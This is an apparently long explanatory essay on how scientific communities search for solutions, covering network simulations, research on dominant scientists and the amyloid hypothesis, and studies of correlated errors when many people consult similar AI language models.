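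Researchers often study such problems with a model from theoretical biology called an NK landscape. A solution consists of N yes-or-no choices, and each choice's contribution to the score depends on K other choices. When K is zero, the choices don't interact and the landscape has a single peak. When K is N − 1, the scores of similar solutions are unrelated. For values of K in between, similar solutions have somewhat similar scores, and there are many peaks where someone can get stuck.

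David Lazer and Allan Friedman used these landscapes in 2007 to study groups that share solutions. As *Better than Best* (Wu 2023) describes their model, each person copies the best solution among her contacts if it is better than her own. Otherwise, she tries changing one part of her own solution. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but sparsely connected groups eventually found better solutions.

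For example, suppose one baker tries the longer rise and scores 60, while another tries the hotter oven and scores 50. If the second immediately copies the first, both are stuck at 60. If she doesn't hear about the longer rise until she has made two more changes, she reaches 90, and the first baker can then copy her. Bakers who copy too early miss the best recipe even though their scores contain no error, whereas groups in the bandit models abandon a good option after bad luck.

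Wu tested a different way to delay convergence. Her agents faced problems with 20 yes-or-no choices, which allow more than a million solutions. Each agent copied a randomly chosen contact whose solution was better than her own, rather than always copying the best solution she saw. Groups using this rule improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions on average. The advantage appeared in every setting Wu tried where agents didn't copy one another every round. It was less reliable when they copied every round, because they had too little time to improve one solution before copying another.

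If a third baker still scores 40, for example, copying the recipe that scores 50 improves her score and puts her closer to the recipe that scores 90. People who follow Wu's rule accept a smaller immediate gain, but never adopt a worse solution. They may still prefer to let others follow it, because in mixed groups, agents who always copied the best solution did better early on and eventually adopted the same good solution as everyone else.

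### What people do when they search together

Real people don't follow fixed rules about when to copy. Winter Mason, Andy Jones and Robert Goldstone (2008) asked groups of people to guess numbers and gave them points according to a hidden rule. Participants could see the guesses and scores of the people they were connected to. When the scores rose to a single peak, fully connected groups found it fastest. When there were several peaks, groups with more limited connections did better, because fewer people settled too soon on a good number that wasn't the best.

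Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd reported a stronger benefit from partial isolation in 2016. Teams of six worked on a task in which each invention made further inventions possible. Teams whose members all saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies. Wu and O'Connor explain that too little early exploration closed off later possibilities. Less connected teams were much more likely to reach those technologies, because small groups followed different paths and then combined what they had found. The exchange mattered as much as the isolation, since a group that never learned of the other path could not have combined the two.

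In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched for the highest-scoring point on a map. Groups did better when their networks spread information quickly, even though the map had a hard-to-find peak that was expected to favour slow networks. Each participant had three contacts in every network, but the networks differed in how many steps information needed to reach everyone. The experiments therefore did not compare full connection with isolation.

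Mason and Watts attributed their result to how people chose between copying and exploring, a choice that the network influenced. Lazer and Friedman's agents always copied a better solution, but people sometimes kept exploring even when they could see one. The tasks also differed. Someone searching a map can try a distant point at any time, so early agreement doesn't have to prevent a later discovery. In Derex and Boyd's task, a team that had followed only one path lacked inventions it needed from the other path. Partial isolation therefore seems most useful when people copy readily and discoveries depend on earlier ones. Slower communication may not help with every difficult problem.

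### Groups with different ways of solving problems

Two people who start from the same solution can explore different alternatives if they use different methods. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem stating that a group of randomly chosen problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individual problem solvers.

Suppose a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Engineers can turn either of the two worst solutions into the one worth 3, but can't improve it further. Mathematicians can turn the solution worth 3 into the one worth 4, but can't improve the others. If each solution is equally likely as a starting point, an engineer working alone ends with 3.25 points on average and a mathematician with 2.75. Two engineers still average 3.25, because the second gets stuck where the first did. An engineer and a mathematician who take turns always reach 4.

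If half of a large population are engineers, the best hundred individuals are all engineers and average 3.25. A hundred people chosen at random almost certainly include both professions, so they reach 4. Even two people chosen at random average 3.5.

Hong and Page's theorem generalises this example. It assumes that everyone ranks the solutions in the same way, that nobody's work makes a solution worse, and that no one always finds the best solution alone. It also assumes that somebody in the pool can improve every solution except the best one, and that one type of solver is better on average than every other type. If the population is large enough, then for some group size, a random group outperforms a group of the best individuals. This happens because the random group includes everyone needed to keep improving the solution, while the best individuals all get stuck in the same places.

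In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that Hong and Page's theorem is nearly trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that a sufficiently varied group will find the best solution, and the supposedly best group contains only copies of one person. Hong and Page had also run simulations in which the best performers were not identical, and randomly chosen groups still did better. Thompson argued that these simulations showed the value of randomness rather than diversity.

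Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the groups succeeded in the simulations because their methods varied, not because Hong and Page had chosen the members at random. This answers the point about randomness well, since a mathematician would help the engineers just as much if someone had picked her deliberately. But his reply doesn't make the theorem's assumptions more realistic. In particular, an actual group may be stuck on a solution that nobody available knows how to improve.

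Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues also found that groups of the best performers could outperform random groups on more orderly simulated landscapes, where skill carried over between problems. Hong and Page had given the solutions random values, so someone who did well on one problem had no particular advantage on the next. The simulations therefore give little reason to replace experts with random people in a field where expertise is real, though they do support looking beyond individual records when the top candidates all use the same methods.

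### Groups with different standards

Unlike Hong and Page's solvers, scientists may disagree about which solutions are better, even when they have the same evidence. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, give examples from research on photosynthesis. Justus von Liebig developed a model of it in 1843 because he wanted to increase crop production, while Adolf Baeyer proposed one in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later researchers adapted parts of earlier models for their own purposes.

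Michelini and Osorio simulated this on an NK landscape. In their standard version, 30 agents explore solutions made of ten yes-or-no choices, and each agent scores solutions by her own standards. The researchers varied how much those standards differed, who heard from whom, and whether agents shared only the solution they preferred or also the one they had just tried.

In groups with identical standards, sparse networks again found better solutions but took longer. Groups with different standards did best when all the agents heard from one another and shared what they had tried as well as what they liked. A baker who wants tasty bread might reject a recipe for a loaf that keeps for a week, which a colleague would love. If she reports only her favourite recipe, the colleague never hears of the one she rejected. A sparse network has the same effect, because the people in between may not pass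 on a recipe they don't want themselves.

Groups that shared fully and disagreed about roughly 30 per cent or more of what they evaluated did better than groups with identical standards, even when the groups with identical standards used the sparse network that suited them. The threshold depended on how difficult the problem was and how many different views there were. When there were only two views on each disputed point, groups with that much disagreement no longer did better. Groups with identical standards were ahead in the first 30 to 40 rounds.

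Success here means that each agent is satisfied by her own standards. Michelini and Osorio also tested what happened when one agent's standards were correct and determined whether everyone succeeded. In that case, groups whose members had different standards never did better than groups whose members agreed, and they did worse on average as disagreement grew. Different standards can therefore help scientists who have different legitimate aims, but these simulations give no reason to expect them to help a group find a single right answer.

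Sharing everything may also be hard to arrange. Researchers have to spend time describing an approach that did not work for them, and they seldom get credit for doing so, even if a colleague needs exactly that approach.

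## Dominant scientists and rival lines of research

A researcher with an unusual approach needs funders to pay for it and journals to publish it, and the leading scientists in her field often advise both. If few people pursue a rival line of research, the leaders may have blocked it or frightened people away from it. But they may also have persuaded people with good reasons, or the rival line may just be worse.

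### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because it convinces those opponents. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". Taken literally, it implies that older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones.

Researchers who tested Planck's principle found little support for it. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond found that age was only a minor factor in how scientists responded to Darwin's theory of evolution. A study of geologists found that older ones accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, quotes Wray's verdict in 2023 that the principle "is a myth".

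These tests concern famous theories that won. Such theories are rare, and scientists have much to lose by resisting them once they appear. A leader may have more influence over ordinary research, where many modest ideas compete and none is obviously right. The tests also can't detect a theory that nobody developed because a leader stood in the way.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

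*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked for this kind of influence in ordinary biomedical research. The study started with 12,935 eminent life scientists who had large grants, many citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. Deaths are useful here because a scientist may retire or change subject when her field is running out of ideas, whereas a death, especially a sudden one, is seldom related to the state of the field.

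The researchers defined subfields very narrowly. They took each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used software from PubMed, the medical database, to find other papers on the same topic. For example, the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz had 12 such papers, and the software found 72 articles related to one of them. Each paper and its related articles formed one subfield, for a total of 3,076 subfields across the 452 stars.

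Azoulay and colleagues compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. Each comparison paper appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two stars were within five years of each other in age.

The comparison matters because subfields grow and shrink even when no star dies. Suppose outsiders publish ten papers a year in a subfield before its star dies and nine a year afterwards. In a similar subfield whose star survives, they go from ten to eight. Outsiders' output fell in both subfields, but the death appears to have raised it by an eighth, from the eight papers expected without the death to nine. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two subfields would have followed the same path if both stars had lived. In the study, the subfields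 being compared followed similar paths until the deaths.

After a star died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Total output rose by about 5.2 per cent, but the margin of error includes no change. The total could rise despite the fall among co-authors because they had written only about 11 per cent of the papers. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) fell by 23 per cent for co-authors and rose by 12 per cent for others. Both changes in publications grew over the following years. Output by non-collaborators also rose when the death was sudden.

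These totals leave out the star's own papers, so they show how other people responded, but not whether the subfield produced more than it would have if the star had lived.

The increase in outsiders' papers came mostly from papers that were later cited many times. The table ranks each paper against all others in the database from the same year.

| Later citations | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
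|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last three are too large to be. But citations are an imperfect measure of value. After a star dies, authors who would have cited the star's next paper have to cite somebody else's, so a newcomer's paper might attract more citations without being any better.

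Most of the new papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research and on work from outside it. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by 14 per cent, while the number that cited some of its work did not increase. But the newcomers rarely overturned the subfield's accepted ideas, and Azoulay and colleagues instead describe many small changes of direction.

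### Why outsiders had stayed away

Stars could have blocked outsiders by controlling money or journals, but Azoulay and colleagues found little sign of this. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Leaving out those six hardly changed the results. But this doesn't rule out informal influence, such as a harsh anonymous review or a word with a colleague on a panel, because the data don't record either.

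The researchers think outsiders were mostly reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Outsiders published 13 per cent more papers after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, but only 4 per cent more after the deaths of the others. When the researchers divided stars by grant funding instead, the increases were 18 per cent for the better-funded stars and 1 per cent for the others.

An outsider might stay away because she expects a hostile reception, or because she expects the star to solve the problem first. Staying away for the second reason need not harm science. She would get little credit for solving the problem after the star, so she may sensibly choose one on which she can add more. The newcomers' use of different literature suggests that some of them were doing work the star would not have done, but it can't show why they had stayed away earlier.

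The star's collaborators could apparently still limit outsiders' entry after the star died. Among the more highly cited stars, outsiders' papers rose by 19 per cent where the collaborators had received a smaller share of the subfield's NIH funding, and by 9 per cent where they had received a larger share. The increase was 14 per cent in subfields with looser networks of co-authors and 7 per cent in those with tighter ones. These differences are in the same direction, but several could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues treat them as correlations, because subfields with powerful collaborators may differ in other ways.

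The star's age matters for how one reads Planck. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, while for older stars it was small and uncertain. So the study is a better fit for the idea that a dominant person can hold back rivals than for the idea that old people resist new theories. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), on the rise of deep learning in AI, similarly argues that the position and influence of established scientists often matter more than their age alone.

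*Innovation by Displacement* (2025) overstates the star study's findings when it describes the study as "empirically confirming" Planck's claim. The study did not measure whether opponents changed their minds, and the newcomers seldom brought the kind of new truth Planck meant. Azoulay and colleagues themselves write only that their results lend credence to his remark.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) also reject the conclusion that science would be better off without stars. In the 2018 revision of their working paper, they called it "quite unlikely" that stars are a net loss, given how much stars had achieved. They complained that stars keep control of their fields "a bit too long". The outsiders who moved in were also unusually likely to become stars themselves, and might one day have the same effect on others.

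The deaths also did not increase research overall. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A young field could even benefit from a gatekeeper who keeps people working with the same methods long enough to make progress. For these reasons, Azoulay and colleagues drew no policy conclusions. They also warned against applying the results to fields organised differently from the academic life sciences, such as particle physics, where whoever controls the expensive equipment may decide who takes over.

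### The amyloid hypothesis

The best-known recent accusation that leading scientists blocked their rivals comes from research on Alzheimer's disease. People with the disease have clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta in their brains. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the build-up of this fragment sets off the disease, so removing the fragment or preventing its build-up should help. Researchers had good reason to take this seriously, because some families with an inherited, early-onset form of Alzheimer's carry mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid.

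In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported a less flattering reason for the hypothesis's dominance in STAT's *How an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure*. She wrote that its most influential supporters had systematically thwarted alternatives. According to The Free Press, her evidence included more than two dozen interviews with scientists whose ideas fell outside the dominant view. They said that believers in amyloid had influenced which studies top journals published and who got grants, tenure and invitations to speak. Some who had tried to start companies said investors and drug firms had repeatedly told them they would back only an amyloid approach.

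These scientists had lost out, so they had a motive to blame the people who won. But a more specific account comes from a former reviewer for the Alzheimer's Association, a charity that funds research. In a piece for the Good Science Project, the reviewer describes how two reviewers judged each application and then had to agree on a score. The former reviewer would give a 9 to an original proposal that did not involve amyloid, and an amyloid supporter would give it a 1. The reviewer recalls that some supporters were angry with the applicants and determined to deny them funding.

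If the two reviewers split the difference, the proposal gets a 5. Suppose the charity funds only proposals that score at least 7, half of its reviewers are this hostile, and it assigns reviewers at random. Three quarters of the rival proposals would then get at least one hostile reviewer and fail, even if every other reviewer gave them a 9. The hostile reviewers would not need to coordinate or even know one another. Begley wrote that the amyloid camp was neither organised nor nefarious, and that its members truly believed their approach was the surest way to a drug.

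Reviewers may also mark down rival ideas without meaning to. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists were more willing to adopt AI-generated research ideas that resembled their own work, even after controlling for their ratings of each idea's quality. But these scientists were choosing ideas for themselves, and reviewers might judge other people's applications differently. Senior scientists adopted fewer of the ideas, but that could reflect distrust of AI rather than of novelty.

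Defenders of amyloid research, like their rivals, accuse editors of shutting them out. In 2025, a scientist commented on Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's researchers, about *Doctored*, a book by the journalist Charles Piller that alleges misconduct in the field. The commenter reported that most of the Alzheimer's scientists they had spoken to deplored the book's methods and conclusions, and that some had tried to respond in *Science* but had been unable to. *The New York Times* had published an opinion article by Piller but rejected a rebuttal. The commenter also worried that the publicity would put patients off drugs that might help them. The commenter didn't discuss how reviewers treated rival grant applications, which matters more here.

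Drug trials have given the hypothesis some support. After many failures, a trial of lecanemab, an antibody that removes amyloid, reported a benefit in 2022. Over 18 months, people with early Alzheimer's who received it declined about 27 per cent more slowly than those who received a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. A trial of another antibody, donanemab, reported a benefit of similar size in 2023. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and neither stops the disease.

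Critics were not impressed by lecanemab's small benefit. Ralph Nixon, who has long studied an alternative explanation, told Quanta Magazine that anyone who claimed victory for the amyloid hypothesis based on the drug was using "the lowest possible bar" (*What Causes Alzheimer's?*, 2022). The result could mean that amyloid is only one of several causes, or that treatment began too late.

The trials count against the harshest criticism, that amyloid was a dead end. They can't show that the field divided its effort well, because even the best approach can have too many people working on it, as with the ten chemists. We can't tell what the field lost by neglecting other approaches without knowing what those approaches would have found. The testimony makes it plausible that some reviewers suppressed rival work, but it doesn't show how often they did, or whether a cure or a better drug would exist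 if they hadn't.

### Centralised communities and repeated findings

The effect of concentration on accuracy is easier to see when someone can check the answers. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. They compared the claims with the results of a large programme in which robots had tested thousands of drugs on human cells. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' results went in the same direction. About 56 per cent of the claims replicated, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

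The researchers then looked at 2,493 claims that several papers supported and for which the robots' results were consistent across conditions. They called a community centralised if a few authors had contributed to many of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. For example, if 70 per cent of claims replicated in the least centralised communities (odds of 7 to 3), about 46 per cent would replicate in the most centralised.

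Pairs of papers with an author in common reached the same conclusion about a drug's effect 98.9 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for pairs with no author in common. Yet claims from overlapping teams were less likely to match the robots' results. Correlated errors would produce both the higher agreement and the lower accuracy. In Danchev and colleagues' model, a claim with wide support from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

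A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, suggests another explanation, that outside laboratories may prefer to work on findings that hold up widely. If so, those findings would attract many independent authors because they were reliable, and breaking up centralised groups would not make results more reliable.

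Danchev and Evans replied in the same post. Evans thought it more likely that laboratories don't publish results that contradict their earlier ones than that outsiders know in advance which claims are right. Danchev argued that if outsiders had merely avoided unreliable findings, the remaining papers should often contradict one another, but they almost always agreed. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a laboratory that always uses the same cells and methods might keep getting a result that is real under those conditions, and outsiders might still avoid the topic because they can't reproduce it. Danchev accepted that the findings show an association, not a cause.

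One exploratory result resembles that of the star study. Among 295 well-supported claims, those that overlapping teams had both reported and confirmed ended up with much more centralised communities than those that independent teams had confirmed. Danchev and colleagues suggest that outsiders may stay away from a topic once a close-knit group has claimed it. If so, the topic would get fewer new ideas and have fewer people who might notice that an old one was wrong.

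### When a field is too large to read

Old work can stay dominant even if no individual has much power. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that the most-cited papers were harder to displace in fields that published more papers each year.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
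|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work rather than build on it | 49% | 13% |

A paper counts as disruptive here if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

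Chu and Evans propose two reasons. People with too much to read judge a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so authors present their work as an extension of those. And when new ideas arrive very quickly, they compete for attention and none has time to build a following. In small fields, papers that reached the most-cited 0.1 per cent typically took about nine years to do so. In the largest fields they took less than a year, which suggests that papers there either become famous almost at once or not at all.

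Even veteran researchers cited the famous papers more as their field grew, so replacing veterans with younger people would not solve the problem, contrary to what Planck's remark might suggest.

The results don't establish that size is the cause. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans acknowledge that researchers in a small field may explore several directions until they find a fruitful one, which then makes the field grow. The famous papers would then dominate because they were good. Field size still had an effect after Chu and Evans allowed for the passage of time, but that doesn't rule this out. Researchers may also cite a famous paper without agreeing with it, and a large field may contain many small specialities in which new ideas do well.

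Funders' preferences may add to the problem. *Displacing Science* (2024) reports that the NIH and the US National Science Foundation tend to support work that combines existing ideas in unusual ways rather than work that displaces them. A funder can have this preference without wanting to protect any particular theory.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Suppression and deterrence can look the same in publication records. Suppose outsiders submit 40 grant applications a year in a field with a dominant leader, and ten succeed. After the leader's death, 15 succeed. If outsiders still submitted 40, reviewers have become more willing to fund them. If they submitted 60, reviewers are still funding a quarter of applications, and the leader had been deterring outsiders from applying. Azoulay and colleagues had data on grants awarded and papers published, but not on rejected applications or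 manuscripts.

Scientists may also have followed the leader for good reasons. Each explanation would leave different traces.

| Explanation | Why few people pursue the rival approach | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Reviewers and editors turn down good work on it | Supporters of the leading theory give the same proposals lower scores than other reviewers do, and rejected projects succeed when somebody else funds them |
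| Deterrence | People expect a hostile reception or a lost race | Applications rise after the leader leaves, while the share that succeeds stays the same |
| Rational following | People think the leader is more likely to be right | Their independent impressions favour the rival more than their all-things-considered views do |
| Plain merit | The rival approach is worse | People who don't know the leader's opinion also reject it, and it does badly when it gets a fair trial |

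More than one explanation can be true at once. If people know that reviewers are hostile, they may not apply, so a fair-looking success rate doesn't prove that reviewers are fair. If everyone follows a leader's judgment, reviewers may sincerely give rival proposals low scores.

The star study gives some evidence that rational following and plain merit don't fully explain why people stayed away while a leader was alive. His death does not make his theory less likely to be true or worsen his past record, so people who had stayed away only for those reasons should have kept away. But he also stops producing new results, which might make his approach less promising and the alternatives relatively more attractive.

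The investors' refusals are the hardest part of the testimony about amyloid to interpret. Investors stood to make money from a drug that worked, so they may have judged the alternatives to be worse, or trusted the leading scientists who said so. The reviewer's account is easier to test, because a charity or government agency could compare different reviewers' scores for the same application. It could also assign reviewers at random and fund some of the proposals on which they disagreed most. If the rival proposals then did as well as the others, that would be much stronger evidence of suppression than interviews with the people who lost out.

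## AI models as a common adviser

People can make the same mistake without ever meeting because they asked the same AI language model, just as reviewers can turn down the same proposals because they believe the same theory. People in every profession consult these models, and a few companies make the most popular ones, so a model's mistake can reach people who have no leader, journal or colleague in common. Researchers call a community that relies on one source in this way, and so fails together, an epistemic monoculture.

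A shared model can greatly reduce the effective number of judges in a group even if people give its answer little weight. Suppose a hundred people estimate next year's wheat harvest, and their own errors are independent. Each asks the same model, whose typical error is as large as theirs, and gives its answer a fifth of the weight. The correlation between any two people's errors is then about 0.06, and the formula for the effective number of judges gives about 15. If they give the model's answer half the weight, the correlation rises to 0.5 and the effective number falls to about two.

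### Whether different models make different mistakes

Consulting different models would help if the models made different mistakes. Spiro (2026) tested whether they do in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a single-author preprint, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies and are now old. Each model gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. If a model gave a probability of 70 per cent to something that didn't happen, its error was 0.7.

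The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so together they count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. In the wheat example, if each of the hundred people gave half the weight to a different model, and the models' errors were this similar, the group would count as about 2.6 independent judges, compared with two if everyone used the same model. Some models may have learned outcomes during training, but the correlation was 0.78 when Spiro left out the questions on which all three were confident and right.

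The figure exaggerates how similar the models' mistaken beliefs are, because chance shifts every forecaster's error in the same direction. Suppose two people forecast tosses of a fair coin, each independently picking 40 or 60 per cent at random as the probability of heads. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.96, since both forecasts are much too low when the coin lands heads and much too high when it lands tails. Spiro compares the models with people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from a 2014 publication, which is older than Metaculus.

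The Metaculus crowd's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the three models. If the crowd's error was pure chance that no forecaster could have avoided, a rough correction is to remove that part from the models' errors. The remaining errors would still have a correlation of about 0.5, so the three models would count as about one and a half independent forecasters.

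Tests with fixed right answers avoid this problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On questions with three wrong options, pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60 per cent of the time, against the third expected if they picked among those options at random. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies, so people who compare the best model from each company may get a less independent second opinion than they expect.

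Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might choose them too. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, and pairs of models still failed together more often than these estimates would explain.

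Tieman and Markou also compressed together the answers that pairs of models gave to unrelated, open-ended prompts. Two texts compress into a smaller file when they share more patterns. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning failed together about as often as those whose answers differed least. Someone looking for a useful second model might therefore learn little from comparing the meaning of models' answers to ordinary questions.

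### When it helps to ask several models

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model got 90.5 per cent right, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 per cent. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, because the models make the same mistakes.

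The 15 models were right about 75 per cent of the time on average, and their vote did better than 11 of them. Someone who knows which model is best should follow it, but otherwise the vote is a better choice than a model picked at random. Correlation between the models still made the vote less accurate, since 15 independent voters who were each right 75 per cent of the time would have a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time.

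Manrique and colleagues also found that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which they take to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Voting gives every model equal weight, but a formula fitted to the models' past errors may do better. Douven tested this with 15 models on 94 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The outcomes became known only after the models' training had ended. The simple average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent. A formula with weights learned from 160 earlier questions had an error of 0.241.

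The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', and a model's own accuracy made almost no difference. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, which can make sense when errors are correlated. Suppose two advisers have typical errors of 10 and 20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the first estimates 100 and the second estimates 130, the second has probably overshot, which suggests that the first has too. The best combination gives the first a weight of 4/3 and the second a weight of −1/3, for an answer of 90. Including the second adviser reduces the typical error from 10 to 8.9, even though that adviser is much less accurate.

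The formula in Douven's test was barely better than always answering 50 per cent, and it beat the simple average on only 46 of the 94 questions. The people trading on Manifold were far more accurate. Even when Douven used market prices from around the time the models' training ended, the market's squared error was about half the models'. Pooling models can help when people have a record of the models' errors, but it didn't make up for how little information these models had about the questions.

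### When people follow the advice

Similar models make people's errors similar only if people take their advice. Spiro looked for signs that people were doing so in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following February, the crowd's forecasts had moved slightly towards those the three models later gave, but they had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved about 2 per cent of the way towards the models' forecasts, a shift that could easily be due to chance.

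This is weak evidence that people were not following the models. If the real effect was as large as the estimate, a study of this size had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. It also covered only the first few months after ChatGPT's release, before the three models existed. Metaculus forecasters may also be less likely than most people to copy a model.

If people do take the advice, their group may become more accurate. As with a human leader, that depends on how accurate the group would be without the adviser. A committee of three whose members are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently would become much more accurate if they all adopted the answers of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. A committee of 11 such members would become slightly less accurate.

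Few committees have 11 members with independent errors, so an accurate model could improve many committees' decisions. On the questions about Colombian law, 15 people who all followed the best model would have done better than 15 who each followed a different model and then voted. But on Metaculus, the crowd's squared error would have nearly doubled, from 0.084 to 0.161, if everyone had copied the best of the three models.

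Even accurate advice can cause problems when people depend on several separate chances. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case careful human recruiters would have rejected them repeatedly too.

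An unusual grant proposal could face the same problem if reviewers at every charity and agency used similar models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) argues that AI-written peer reviews are already changing the criteria for judging scientific papers, including those written without AI.

### A common adviser in the search for solutions

A common adviser can also narrow a search, even if nobody takes advice that makes her own solution worse. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 researchers on an NK landscape with 20 yes-or-no choices. Each researcher can explore only the choices within her expertise on her own. In a typical round, she has a 10 per cent chance of looking at her contacts' solutions and copying the best one if it beats hers. Otherwise, she either tries changing one choice herself or asks an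 AI system, which can advise on ten of the 20 choices.

The simplest system advises everyone to copy those ten choices from whoever currently has the best solution. It might advise a baker to use the best baker's flour and rising time, which suit the best baker's oven but perhaps not hers. She would reject the advice if it made her bread worse, but she would have lost a round in which she could have tried something else.

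This system helped when the ten choices it covered depended little on the other ten and researchers consulted it in moderation. When the two sets of choices depended heavily on each other, it brought little or no benefit, and frequent use left the community with worse solutions than it would have found without AI. Diversity fell by 25 per cent on average, but this was not always harmful, because researchers sometimes converged on a better solution.

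Early results were a poor predictor of whether the system would help in the end. It brought substantial gains in the first tenth of the simulation, whatever the researchers' expertise. Small gains remained at the end when each researcher could explore only five choices on her own, but the early gains often turned into losses when each could explore 15, because these researchers would have found better solutions if they had kept exploring.

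Fazelpour and colleagues then varied the advice. In one version, the system copied its recommendation from a random member of the top tenth, but this still helped only when the two halves were largely separate. In another, it recommended to each researcher the single change that would most improve her solution. This helped on a much wider range of problems, and helped more when researchers focused on the choices the system couldn't advise on. A real system would need to know a great deal about each researcher's work to give such advice, and Fazelpour and colleagues call the design highly idealised.

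### Whether AI has narrowed research so far

The best-known evidence that AI narrows research comes from Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They identified about 311,000 papers that used AI methods among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, and measured how widely batches of papers spread across topics. The AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than the others. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22 per cent less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations as those who didn't, so individuals had good reason to use it.

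This study is mostly about older kinds of machine learning, which scientists used where they had plenty of data, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a shared adviser. It also compares AI papers with other papers, so a narrower range of topics among the AI papers doesn't show that scientists as a whole are studying fewer topics. Other scientists may still be working on the rest.

Two studies of the period since ChatGPT's release found little sign of narrowing. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed about the same in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began years before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but this was largely because journals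 had added standard passages on matters such as licensing and authors' contributions. Most of the apparent change disappeared when the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases.

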